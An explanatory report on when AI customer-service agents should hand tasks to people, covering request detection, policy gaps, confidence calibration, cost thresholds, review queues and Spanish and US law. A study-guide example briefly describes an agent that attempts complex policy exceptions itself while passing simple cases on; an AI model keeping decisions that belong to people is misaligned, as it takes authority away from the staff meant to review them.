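# When an AI agent should hand a task to a human: explicit requests, policy rules, stalled progress and self-reported confidence

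## What is a handoff trigger, and how can one go wrong?

A handoff trigger is a condition that causes an AI agent to pass a task to a person. An agent here is a large language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as an order database or a code editor, with some freedom over what to do next. Companies use agents to answer customers and write software, usually with people available to take over the cases an agent cannot or should not finish alone.

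Some triggers are easy to check from outside, such as a customer typing "get me a manager" or a refund exceeding a fixed limit. Others rest on estimates, like the agent's rating of its own confidence or a reading of the customer's mood. Published advice to developers conflicts on whether such estimates should trigger a handoff.

Many sources call a handoff an "escalation", but support departments also use that word for other things. SupportLogic's *Understanding Escalation Prediction* (2026), a paper from a company that sells escalation-prediction software, counts at least five distinct events under that name, including a customer's formal demand for management attention and an account that is likely to leave. "Handoff" can also mean a transfer between two agents, as in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, where a triage agent passes a delivery question to an order-management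 agent. In this report, a handoff always goes to a person, who receives either the whole task or the decision that blocks it.

### One refund, four ways to proceed

*Escalation and Human-in-the-Loop*, a chapter of an unofficial study guide to an Anthropic exam, outlines a case in which a customer writes that an $89.99 item arrived damaged and that she wants her money back. To fill in the outline, suppose the seller's written policy promises a replacement for damaged goods, allows refunds on unused goods within 30 days, and has no rule for a customer who refuses the replacement.

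For a while the agent can simply continue. It verifies the customer's identity, finds the order, and offers the replacement that the policy promises.

The agent's search by name may return two customers. The agent should then ask the customer a clarifying question, since she can supply the missing email address or order number. The study guide also recommends this when there are multiple matches, and warns against guessing. The question adds one turn to the conversation, and the agent keeps the task.

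Now she turns down the replacement. If the seller lets the agent propose refunds but not issue them, the agent can seek approval for that one action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the software records an interruption and returns a saved state instead of executing the call. Once a person approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes where it stopped, even hours later. AWS recommends stricter approval for riskier actions: steps that only read data need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions need something stricter.

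A handoff gives the employee more than a yes-or-no decision. The policy does not settle what the seller owes this customer, so someone has to decide that before there is a sensible refund to approve. In the study guide's version, the employee sees only a summary from the agent, which gives the customer and order numbers, the cause of the problem, the steps already tried, the amount, a recommended action and the reason for the transfer. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* recommends also sending the transcript and account history, so that the customer does not have to start over.

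Approval and handoff are easy to confuse because both involve a person. But a request for approval presupposes that the agent already has a defensible proposal. If the agent asks a busy reviewer to approve an $89.99 refund, the reviewer may well click yes without noticing a gap in the policy.

### What it takes to check each trigger

An *explicit request* is the simplest trigger to check. The customer's words are in the conversation, and anyone who reads it can confirm them.

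A *policy rule* reserves certain cases for people. Some rules can be applied by checking a single fact. In *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Certification*, the opening part of the same study guide, a few lines of code intercept each call to the refund tool and redirect any refund over $500 to a person, regardless of the model's judgment. Other rules require reading the whole policy to find a *policy gap*, which is a request that the written policy doesn't cover or covers ambiguously. The damaged item is an example, even though at $89.99 it passes the $500 check.

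*Stalled progress* means that the agent keeps acting but no longer gets closer to completing the task. Checking for it requires a log of the agent's actions and some idea of what completion would look like. OpenAI's approach is to limit the number of retries or actions and bring in a person when the agent exceeds that limit, for instance after several failed attempts to understand what the customer wants. Anyone can verify the count, but it is only a proxy for progress.

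*Self-reported confidence* is the agent's own statement, usually a number, of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. A practitioner's blog post, *Designing Approval Gates for Autonomous AI Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026), describes the usual method, which is to ask the agent in an extra prompt, after it has planned an action, how certain it is that the action is correct. Nobody can tell on the spot whether a rating of 80% on a single refund is accurate. That takes many finished cases with known outcomes, which show whether the agent is right about 80% of the time when it gives that rating.

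A *sentiment signal* is an estimate of the user's emotional state, made from words or voice. It is tempting to file it with self-reported confidence, since both are scores that come out of a model. But sentiment is an inference about another person and involves no introspection by the agent. Webex, whose software runs contact centers, computes a score from −100 to +100 out of the customer's utterances, gives more weight to those near the end, and labels anything below −45 negative. (Webex scores completed interactions, so this particular number arrives too late to trigger a handoff in the conversation it describes.)

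The two estimates can therefore fail in different ways. A sentiment signal may measure the customer's mood accurately and still have no bearing on whether the agent can do the job. For example, a furious customer who is plainly owed a replacement is easier to help than a cheerful one who wants an exception. Self-reported confidence is at least an estimate of the agent's chance of success, but it may be inaccurate.

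Explicit requests, policy rules and stalled progress are *observable triggers*, meaning that one can check them against the conversation, the log or a written rule without asking the agent how it judges itself. The line between these triggers and self-reported confidence is not sharp, because applying a rule can also take judgment. In the study guide's example of a policy gap, a customer asks for a discount because a competitor sells the item for 30% less, while the policy covers price adjustments only on the seller's own site. The guide treats the request as one the policy doesn't cover and recommends a handoff, but a reasonable reader could take the same policy to mean no. Some model, often the agent itself, has to judge which reading is right. A supervisor can still check that judgment later by comparing the policy with the request, and may disagree with it.

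The blurring also happens in the other direction, because a confidence score doesn't have to rely on self-assessment. tianpan.co suggests building a substitute score from facts in the log: whether the action matches an explicit instruction from the user, whether the input passed validation, and whether earlier tools returned errors.

### Missed and needless handoffs

A trigger can fail in two ways. A *missed handoff* is a case that should have gone to a person but that the agent kept and got wrong. A *needless handoff* is a case that went to a person although the agent would have handled it correctly.

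An agent can hand over tasks it could finish and also keep tasks it should hand over. A sample question in the study guide's *Exam Domain Notes* describes a support agent that resolves 55% of issues against a target of 80%, because it hands over simple cases and attempts complex policy exceptions by itself. How often this agent hands over cases matters less than which cases it chooses. Telling it to hand over more often would send staff more of the policy exceptions but also more of the simple cases, and telling it to hand over less often would leave more of both with the agent.

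Common measures can hide needless handoffs. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude*, its public guide for developers of support agents, sets a target of at least 95% for "escalation accuracy", which compares the conversations that the agent correctly escalated with those it should have escalated but didn't. Taken literally, this measure would give 100% to an agent that handed over every conversation. The needless handoffs would show up only in a separate figure, the share of inquiries that the agent handles without human intervention, for which Anthropic suggests 70–80%. How many needless handoffs to accept in order to prevent a missed one depends on the consequences of each.

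### Calibration and discrimination

When a handoff is triggered by a score with a cut-off, the score's calibration and discrimination both matter. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases rated 80% succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks successes above failures, whatever its absolute values. A score can have either property without the other.

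Imagine ten cases, of which the agent would get seven right and three wrong, and three different scores for them.

| | Ratings of the 7 successes | Ratings of the 3 failures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | all 70% | all 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | all 99% | all 95% | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Score C | all 99% | 95%, 95%, 99% | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and 0 is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the cases into bands of stated confidence (say 60–70%, 70–80% and so on), takes the gap between average stated confidence and actual success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases:

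ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |success rate in band − average confidence in band|

Score A puts every case in one band, where the stated 70% matches the actual success rate of 70%, so the error is zero. Score B puts every case in the top band with an average of 97.8%, but the success rate is still 70%, a gap of 27.8 points.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. Score A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Score B ranks all 21 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Score C ranks 14 correctly and ties on the seven that involve the failure rated 99%, so its AUROC is 17.5 ÷ 21, or about 0.83.

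Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a trigger, because any cut-off either hands over all ten cases, seven of them needlessly, or hands over none and misses the three failures. Score B is badly overconfident, but a rule that hands over every case rated below 97% separates the cases without a mistake. Finding that cut-off requires past cases with known outcomes. A developer who took the ratings at face value and set the cut-off at 90% would miss all three failures. Calibration matters most when the rating itself is used in a calculation, such as a comparison with the failure rate at which a handoff becomes worthwhile.

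### The conflicting advice

Anthropic launched a certification program for consultants in March 2026, and by late July more than 36,000 people held a certificate, according to its *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026). One of the exams, Claude Certified Architect, is for people who design agent systems. Anthropic's public page for the exam, *Claude Certified Architect*, lists the technologies covered but does not mention triggers. Third parties circulate the advice on triggers through the unofficial study guide and a wiki page called *Official Exam Guide*, which restates a document that it attributes to Anthropic and describes as confidential.

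Both recommend a handoff when the customer asks for a person, when the policy has a gap, and when the agent cannot make progress. Both call sentiment and self-reported confidence unreliable. *Escalation and Human-in-the-Loop* argues that mood does not correlate with the complexity of a case, and that a model that rates its own confidence from 1 to 10 "can be confidently wrong". The guide offers no data for either claim, and the 55% in its sample question is part of an exam exercise.

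The reasons are also weaker than they seem. A model with score C above is sometimes confidently wrong, but handing off based on that score would still catch two failures in three with no needless handoffs. The score's usefulness depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. Complexity is also an odd criterion, because the agent may easily handle a complicated case, and a very simple request may need an exception that only a manager can grant.

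Other preparation material mostly repeats the advice. *Exam Overview*, another study guide, lists both signals among the common wrong answers, and Educative's *Introduction to Claude Certification* tells students to use policy gaps and explicit requests instead of negative sentiment. Since all this material prepares people for the same exam, the agreement adds little evidence. The agreement is also incomplete, because ExamLab's *Effective Escalation and Ambiguity Resolution Patterns* includes "setting confidence thresholds" among the topics for the same exam task.

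Much of the advice outside the exam points the opposite way. *Escalation logic and confidence thresholds*, a chapter of an online guide to building AI products, advises developers to let the system send safe replies by itself when confidence is above 0.9, save a draft for human approval when it is above 0.7, and route everything lower to a person. It also recommends handing over any message that the model labels "Furious" or "Angry", or that contains words such as "lawyer" or "injury". TechTarget likewise recommends that people handle highly emotional customers. The site tianpan.co recommends using confidence thresholds to decide how often an agent must seek approval, and describes the agent's answer to the extra prompt as "a calibrated score". But a prompt cannot calibrate a score, and developers can tell whether a score is calibrated only by comparing it with outcomes.

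Part of the conflict over sentiment comes from the double meaning of "escalation". SupportLogic's *Reduce Support Escalations With Analytics-Driven Triage* lists undetected negative sentiment among the four conditions that most often precede an escalation, but there the word means a frustrated customer demanding a call from an executive. The same company's paper on prediction says that such demands often come from frustration rather than technical severity. Mood could therefore be a good predictor of who will ask for a manager but a poor predictor of which cases the agent will get wrong, and both camps would be right about the outcome they care about.

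The sources disagree less about self-reported confidence than their headline advice suggests. The handbook page *Confidence Scores* warns against relying on a model's own rating and prefers other evidence, such as whether several parallel attempts at the same question agree, but it calls calibrated scores "extremely useful" for deciding what to escalate. The exam study guide that rejects the 1-to-10 rating for customer service accepts confidence scores for data extraction, where a model copies values from documents into fields. For that use, it recommends that developers tune the thresholds on labeled examples and keep auditing a sample of the high-confidence results, because an overall accuracy of 97% can hide a 40% error rate on one type of document. An auditor can look up the correct total on an invoice, but there is no correct answer to look up for the customer who refuses a replacement,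 and two competent managers might decide her case differently.

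## When is a handoff worth what it costs?

A handoff is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would have cost more than the person's time. In the refund example, suppose an employee earning $30 an hour spends 12 minutes on each case, so a handoff costs the seller $6. Suppose also that a case the agent gets wrong costs the seller $60 on average, counting undeserved refunds, repeat contacts and lost customers.

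### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent handles a case correctly. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $60. If it hands off, the cost is $6 whatever p is, assuming for now that the employee always gets the case right. Handing off is cheaper when

labour cost < (1 − p) × error cost

which rearranges to

p < 1 − labour cost ÷ error cost

With the seller's numbers, the threshold is 1 − 6/60, or 90%. At p = 95%, the expected error cost is $3, less than the $6 review, so the agent should keep the case. At p = 80%, the expected error cost is $12, so the agent should hand the case off. The *break-even failure rate* is one minus the threshold, here 6/60, or 10%. When the probability of failure is higher than this, a handoff costs less than letting the agent act. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and if a review costs more than an error, no handoff is worth making.

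DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, prove two theorems about this rule, alongside experiments on whether language models follow it. According to the first theorem, if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − labour cost ÷ error cost is the unique threshold that minimizes expected cost. The proof is short. At that value, and at no other, acting and handing off cost the same, so a lower threshold leaves the agent with cases that a person should take, and a higher one pays for reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent. (Strictly, this requires some cases near the threshold. If every case had a p of either 60% or 99%, any cut-off between those values would do equally well.)

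The second theorem covers an agent whose confidence is off by a constant μ, so that it reports p + μ. According to the theorem, expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. An agent that applies the 90% cut-off to its biased estimate is in effect applying a cut-off of 90% − μ to p. If it overstates its chances by five points, it keeps a case with p = 87%, accepting an expected error cost of $7.80 to avoid a $6 review. If it understates them by five points, it hands over a case with p = 93%, spending $6 on review to avoid an expected error cost of $4.20.

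A small bias does little damage, because the misrouted cases all lie near the threshold, where handing off and continuing have nearly the same expected loss. When cases are spread evenly across the range, doubling the bias quadruples the total loss from misrouting, because it doubles both the number of misrouted cases and the average loss on each. Once measured, a constant bias is easy to fix by moving the threshold, for example to 95% for the agent that overstates its confidence by five points. The theorem doesn't cover errors that vary from case to case, which can also harm discrimination.

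### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference, assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (cases where the machine does not name the character), and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

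Under Chow's rule, an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the machine answers only when its confidence is above 1 − c. Setting c to 6/60 gives the seller's 90% threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, the machine answers whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%.

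An error in a confidence estimate matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A support agent that is overconfident about refunds but not about address changes might need a different cut-off for each. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule with any confidence score estimated from data, which includes every score a language model produces.

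Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for rejecting a case, regardless of who gets the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the loss of whoever decides the case next, an approach they called *learning to defer*. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which that person's loss is the same on every case. In their example, a melanoma detection model is inaccurate on non-pigmented melanomas and has low confidence on them. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence.

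Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that when only mistakes count, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. A penalty for using the expert's time, which may vary by case, can be added to the expert's chance of error. They also showed that the handoff can affect what the model should learn. In their toy example, an expert classifies one group of cases perfectly. A simple model trained on all the data learns neither group well, but a model trained with the handoff in mind can ignore the expert's group and learn the other one.

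### Triggers that only say yes or no

Many triggers, such as a refund over the limit or a message containing the word "lawyer", give a yes or no rather than a probability. Such a trigger can still be judged by the failure rate among the cases it flags. Each flagged case costs $6 to hand off, and each failure prevented saves $60, so the trigger saves money when more than 10% of the flagged cases would otherwise have failed.

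Suppose the agent would get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a trigger catches 40% of those failures but also flags 10% of the sound cases. The trigger flags 32 failures and 92 sound cases, so about 26% of the flagged cases are failures, well above the break-even rate of 10%. Reviewing these 124 cases costs $744 and the 48 missed failures cost $2,880, for a total of $3,624. Without handoffs, the seller would pay $4,800 for errors, and handing over all 1,000 cases would cost $6,000.

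This trigger misses most of the failures, and about three in four of its handoffs are unnecessary. It classifies 860 of the 1,000 cases correctly, while a trigger that never fired would classify 920 correctly. It still saves $1,176 because one error costs as much as ten reviews.

Even a much weaker signal can save money. One that catches 15% of failures and flags 10% of sound cases is barely better than picking cases at random. Yet 12 of the 104 cases it flags (11.5%) are failures, and it saves $96. So mood and self-reported confidence could be worth using even if they are as unreliable as the exam guides claim.

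Higher error costs can make weak signals worth using, but only up to a point. The table shows the first trigger at three error costs, with the review still costing $6.

| Cost of one error | No handoffs | Use the trigger | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,600 | $1,704 | $6,000 |
| $60 | $4,800 | $3,624 | $6,000 |
| $200 | $16,000 | $10,344 | $6,000 |

If an error costs $200, the break-even failure rate falls to 3%. The agent fails on 5.5% of the cases the trigger doesn't flag, so a person should take those too. The trigger is better than handing off every case or none only when an error costs between about $23 and $110. With the weaker signal, that range narrows to between $52 and $79.

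### When the person can also be wrong

All of this assumed a perfect employee. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies handoffs from a small model to a larger one that is right with probability q, and the same algebra works for a person. Handing off now costs the labour plus (1 − q) times the cost of an error, which lowers the threshold to

q − labour cost ÷ error cost

If employees get 95% of cases right, the threshold drops from 90% to 85%. In the 1,000-case example, they would make about six errors on the 124 flagged cases, raising the total cost to $3,996. The trigger would no longer save money if they got fewer than about 84% of the flagged cases right.

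That figure should come from the flagged cases, since an employee's average accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy on those cases. Requests that confuse an agent may confuse people too, as with the doctor and the non-pigmented melanoma. Employees who find that three in four handed-over cases were fine may also start to skim, which would lower q for the remaining quarter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision in which reviewers weigh the effort against the benefit, and as a rational one when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

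A company can measure whether human review prevents errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends keeping separate counts of machine errors that reviewers correct, machine errors they accept, correct outputs they needlessly change, and ambiguous cases they send on for a decision. A company that records only that a review took place can't tell whether the review prevented an error.

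### When errors differ in cost

Error costs that average $60 can vary widely from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by case, so each case gets its own threshold. If a mistaken refund costs the seller its full amount, a $6 review breaks even at a failure rate of 30% for a $20 item, 6.7% for the $89.99 item and 1.2% for a $500 item. A rule that sends every refund over $500 to a person is a rough version of this calculation. It makes sense unless the seller has good evidence that the agent gets almost 99% of such refunds right.

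The costs are often guesses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation that their model assumes costs are known and fixed. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had to estimate them for content moderation, where a language model checks posts and videos against a platform's rules. They multiplied the time a review took by the reviewer's hourly pay to get its cost, and projected the revenue lost when customers leave to get the cost of an undetected error. By these estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so under the simple rule a person should review a case only if the model has less than a 36% chance of being right.

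That is a high threshold for human review, and it depends on whose losses count. The estimate covers lost business but not the harm to someone who sees a violent video. If including that harm doubled the cost of an error, the break-even rate would fall from 64% to 32%. Bachar and colleagues chose their cut-off by testing a range of values on held-out data, and the lowest-cost value was near 50%. This is higher than the 36% implied by the 64% break-even rate, at least partly because their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts it for each caught one, which counts errors twice and favours review.

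### When cases have to wait

The $6 price also holds only when someone is free to take the case. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticize work on learning to defer for assuming a fixed price per handoff. A team can handle only so many cases an hour, so each new one delays those behind it. They call the cost of this delay the "shadow price of capacity" and prove that the best policy depends on the backlog. If another handoff delays other customers at a cost of $6, its real cost is $12 and the break-even rate doubles to 20%. When the queue is long, the agent should therefore hand off only the riskier cases.

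Their model also covers an agent that becomes less reliable, as it might after a seller changes its products. The best response is to hand over more cases, even though this lengthens the queue. If reliability falls far enough, no policy can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, estimates how long handoffs wait using a standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals, random handling times and a fixed number of reviewers. At an average of 12 minutes per case, a reviewer can handle 40 cases in an eight-hour day. If the trigger flags 124 cases a day, the backlog grows without limit with three reviewers, while with four the average wait is about seven minutes. If a developer loosens the trigger so that it flags 150 cases a day, the average wait with four reviewers rises to about 42 minutes, so the decision to loosen a trigger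 also affects how many reviewers are needed.

Under *SARC*, a handoff is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. Suppose the agent has sent a replacement order to the warehouse, which ships it after 30 minutes. A person who looks at the order after seven minutes can stop it, but after 42 minutes the parcel is gone. If waits are too long, the company can hire more people, narrow the trigger, or block the action until someone approves it. If the agent goes ahead whenever nobody is available, the trigger stops working when the team is busiest.

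Blocking doesn't help when the delay itself causes harm. In content moderation, a harmful post left up while it awaits review keeps reaching people, and a post taken down in the meantime may turn out to be harmless. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer a month. They argue that fixed thresholds flag too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they have time to spare. Their alternative sends a post to review only if the loss that review could prevent is greater than the delay it would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

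A late review can also prevent less harm. If half the harm from a $60 error has already happened before a person steps in, the review can save only $30, and the break-even rate for a $6 review rises from 10% to 20%.

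## Should a request for a human be granted at once?

When a customer asks for a person, a company can transfer her immediately or let the AI agent try to solve the problem first. Companies and their advisers use both rules, and the choice depends only partly on how well the agent does its job.

### Recognizing a request

The simplest way to recognize a request for a human is to search each message for keywords such as "agent", "human", "representative" or "manager", and start a transfer when one appears. Anyone can read the keyword list and see why a transfer happened. But the software would wrongly transfer someone who writes "my insurance agent needs the invoice", and it would miss a request such as "can I talk to somebody?", which contains none of these words.

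An *intent classifier* is a model that sorts each message into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "wants a person" or "asks about an order". It handles unusual wording better, but developers usually need labelled messages to train it. *Escalation and Human-in-the-Loop* lists automatic classifiers among the unreliable triggers, citing overengineering and a possible lack of training data. Both objections concern the effort of building a classifier rather than its accuracy. They also matter less here, because a company with a chat archive already has messages to label, and two readers will seldom disagree about whether a customer asked for a person.

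Developers can also let the agent detect the request itself, by giving it a transfer tool and telling it in the prompt to call the tool whenever the customer asks for a person. The agent has the whole conversation, so it can tell that "yes please" accepts the transfer it has just offered. But it recognizes the request and acts on it in the same step, so if it keeps talking after "I'd rather speak to someone", the log may not show whether it misread the message or understood it and carried on anyway. A separate classifier records whether it detected a request, and developers can compare that record with what the agent did.

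Some messages are hard to classify by any method. A caller who says only "agent" has probably learned from older phone menus that the word gets a person on the line, so it makes sense to treat it as a request. But a caller who says "the agent I spoke to yesterday promised a refund" is describing an earlier conversation, and one who says "I don't want another agent, just tell me where my parcel is" is asking not to be transferred.

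A customer who writes "Is anyone there?" may have waited two minutes for a reply, may suspect that she is talking to a machine, or may want a person. The agent can reply that it is an automated assistant, that it is still working on the order, and that it can connect her to a person if she likes. Asking once whether a customer wants a person takes little time, but the question becomes an obstacle for customers who have already made clear that they do.

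A customer who demands a manager is asking for someone with authority, not just for a human. If she wants an exception to the returns policy, an employee who can't grant one will help her little more than the agent did, and she will have to ask again. The agent should therefore pass on whether she asked for a manager or for any human.

The study guide also has an example of a customer who calls the quality outrageous and says she is very unhappy, but doesn't ask for a human. It's unclear whether she wants a refund, an apology or a person to talk to. Whether anger alone justifies a handoff is a separate question.

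### Transfer at once, or try first?

The study guide uses both rules, depending on how the customer opens the conversation. When a customer asks to speak to a manager, the agent should call the transfer tool immediately, and the guide warns against replying "I can help with your issue". When a customer complains about quality, the agent should acknowledge her frustration, offer a replacement or a refund, and transfer her only if she then says she wants to talk to someone.

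The guide's loosely worded principle is to transfer a customer only if she "reiterates" her desire for a human, but the customer in its example asks only once, in her second message. A developer who coded the principle literally would make people ask twice, which contradicts the guide's own instruction about the manager. The disagreement is over whether a customer's first clear request should lead to a transfer or one more offer of help.

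Transferring at once respects the customer's choice to deal with a person. She may want one because the problem is embarrassing, or because a machine has already failed her twice on the same order, and she shouldn't have to justify her choice. The agent can also be almost certain of what she wants when she writes "please connect me to a person". If it delays the transfer to offer help, it is guessing what she needs, often before she has described the problem.

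Guaranteeing that people can switch to a human may even make them more willing to start with the agent. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and asked those unwilling to engage with AI what might change their minds. Their most common answer was the ability to switch to a person if needed.

The argument for letting the agent try first is that it can resolve some requests quickly. A caller who says "agent" out of habit may only want to know when a parcel will arrive. The agent can look that up in seconds, while the wait for an employee might be 42 minutes, as in the earlier example of four people handling 150 cases a day. Transferring her would also lengthen the wait for people whose problems need a human decision. Even a customer who does need a person can benefit from being asked for her order number first, because it helps the company send her to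 the right team.

The savings from trying to help first are easy to overstate, though. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person and the agent makes each of them one offer of help. If 30 don't ask again, the seller saves 30 handoffs at $6 each, or $180. The other 70 have to ask twice, so the offer is worthwhile only if each delay costs the seller less than about $2.57 in goodwill. Some of the 30 may also have given up without getting help. If an unsolved case costs $60, three such customers cancel the $180 saving. A company won't notice these customers if it counts every conversation without a transfer as resolved.

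Much of the conflict disappears if the agent puts the customer in the queue as soon as she asks, tells her how long the wait is likely to be, and offers to keep working on the problem in the meantime. She keeps her place and can leave the queue if the agent solves the problem. If an employee is free, the agent can transfer her at once.

### Why the cost model doesn't settle it

An agent that follows the cost model would often refuse a request for a human. With a 98% chance of answering the parcel question correctly, it is well above the seller's 90% threshold, so it would keep the case. One flaw is that the 98% probably comes mostly from customers who were content to talk to the agent. Customers who ask for a person may have harder problems, and some will stop cooperating or hang up if the agent refuses. The seller should measure the agent's success rate on their cases separately.

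The seller can also add a cost of refusal, r, and hand off when

labour cost < (1 − p) × error cost + r

In the parcel example, the expected error cost is $1.20, so r has to exceed $4.80 to justify a $6 transfer. Part of r is an ordinary business loss that the seller can estimate. If every 100 refusals drove away eight more customers, at a loss of $60 each, r would be $4.80.

But the seller doesn't bear all of the customer's losses. A household with only one possible water supplier can't switch, so refusing its request for a human costs the supplier almost nothing. Anyone who thinks the customer's wish matters for its own sake will treat it as a limit on what the company may do, and estimating r can't settle whether they are right.

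### A system that counts requests

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system on a financial platform in which a single keyword isn't enough to transfer a customer to a human. On each turn, a language model reads the message and produces a structured record with one of seven topic labels, a rewritten search query, the account data that the case requires, and a routing signal that can propose a handoff.

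Ordinary program code then decides whether a handoff is appropriate. It keeps counters of clarifying questions and handoff requests, and updates them from turn to turn. Wu and colleagues write this as

M(t+1) = F(M(t), a, â, s)

where M is the stored state with its counters, a is the routing signal, â is the action that the model finally chose on that turn, and s is the topic. If the code doesn't end the turn early, the system searches its help articles and checks the customer's data against business rules. The model then picks an answer, a clarifying question or a handoff, within limits that the code enforces.

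With this design, one misread word need not cause a transfer, and developers can test the decision because the same state always leads to the same result. But a customer who asked clearly may have to repeat herself. Wu and colleagues don't publish the thresholds, so readers can't tell how many requests a transfer takes. The state also resets when the topic changes, which keeps details of one problem from carrying over to another. If the threshold were two requests, and a customer asked for a person about a frozen withdrawal and then again about her account verification, the second request might be counted as the first.

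The system as a whole seems to work well. Reviewers assessed 1,508 conversations from it and 1,508 from an older system that only searched help articles and generated answers. They judged 89.5% of the new system's conversations accurate, against 79.0% of the older system's. Customers came to the two systems by different routes, so part of the gap may reflect who used each. The best version got every turn right in 92.5% of 200 held-out test conversations.

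Wu and colleagues' test set includes turns on which a handoff was the right action, but they report no separate accuracy for those turns and list fuller labelling of actions as future work. The 117 pairs of better and worse choices they used to train the model's final decisions all concerned help articles and clarifying questions. Whether counting requests works better than transferring at the first one remains untested.

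### How many customers want a person?

In a Gartner survey, 87% of customers said access to a person is essential when a company uses generative AI for service. Twilio, which sells communications software, reports that 78% of consumers consider it important to be able to switch from an AI agent to a person.

Customers who want the option of a human don't necessarily want to avoid the agent. Half of the customers Gartner surveyed said that generative AI makes their interactions easier. The evidence for outright avoidance comes from AnswerConnect, a less neutral source because it sells human answering services. Its *FCC Call Center Proposal Could Accelerate AI in Customer Service* (2026) reports that 83% of 6,000 consumers prefer a real person to AI and that one in three would hang up on an AI system, though people may not do what they predict. The National Law Review cites a Data for Progress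 survey in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems more frustrating than human support, but those systems include the old keypad menus.

These figures don't measure how often customers ask for a person, how often companies refuse, or what refused customers do next. Twilio's finding that only 15% of consumers have experienced a seamless handoff from AI to a person comes closest, but the other 85% may include people who never asked for one. Gartner analyst Eric Keller says customers who reach a person only after several failed attempts with AI are less likely to use the tool again, but Gartner's announcement gives no number for this effect.

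Companies have the missing data in their own logs. They could count the conversations in which a customer asked for a human, check which ended in a transfer, and see which customers came back with the same problem or closed their accounts.

### What the law requires

Spain's Law 10/2025 requires companies to let customers deal with a person if they ask to, whichever channel they use (BOE, 2025). It covers companies that provide basic services in Spain, such as water, energy, transport and post. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers there if, in the previous year, the company or its group had at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules of their own sectors first.

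On the phone, a company must on average answer at least 95% of requests for a person within three minutes, according to *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. The three minutes start when the customer asks, so an agent that first spends two minutes on its own solution leaves only one for a person to answer. Monlex (2026), another law firm, adds that the customer must be able to reach a person from the main menu and at any point in the interaction.

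The three-minute limit is hard to meet. If all 124 daily cases in the earlier queueing example were phone requests, four employees would answer only about 56% of them in time. Six would just miss the 95% target, so the seller would need seven.

The Spanish law also gives customers a right to a supervisor if they are dissatisfied with the operator. It defines an operator as a natural person, so this right seems to begin only after the customer has dealt with an employee. If a customer asks a bot for a manager, the company could therefore probably transfer them to ordinary staff.

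The law's preamble mentions a deadline six months after entry into force, which would have been in mid-2026, but Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a leaflet from a certification company, gives 28 December 2026. The preamble is not binding, so the date depends on the transitional provision.

Two US senators introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025. It would require a company that uses AI for customer service to disclose this at the start of each communication and to tell consumers that they may ask for a human operator in the United States. If possible, they should be able to ask by saying "agent". The company would have to transfer them "immediately", so the AI could not offer more help first. Covered communications include writing sent by wire, so text chat probably counts. Companies would certify each year to the Federal Trade Commission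 whether they had complied.

The bill is not law. A House version of the *Keep Call Centers in America Act* followed in August 2025. In June 2026, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, WTFVote's page tracking the Senate bill, still listed referral to a committee as the latest action. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports warnings from industry analysts that the bill could create more problems than it solves. One difficulty is that the bill makes no exception to the immediate transfer when every employee is busy.

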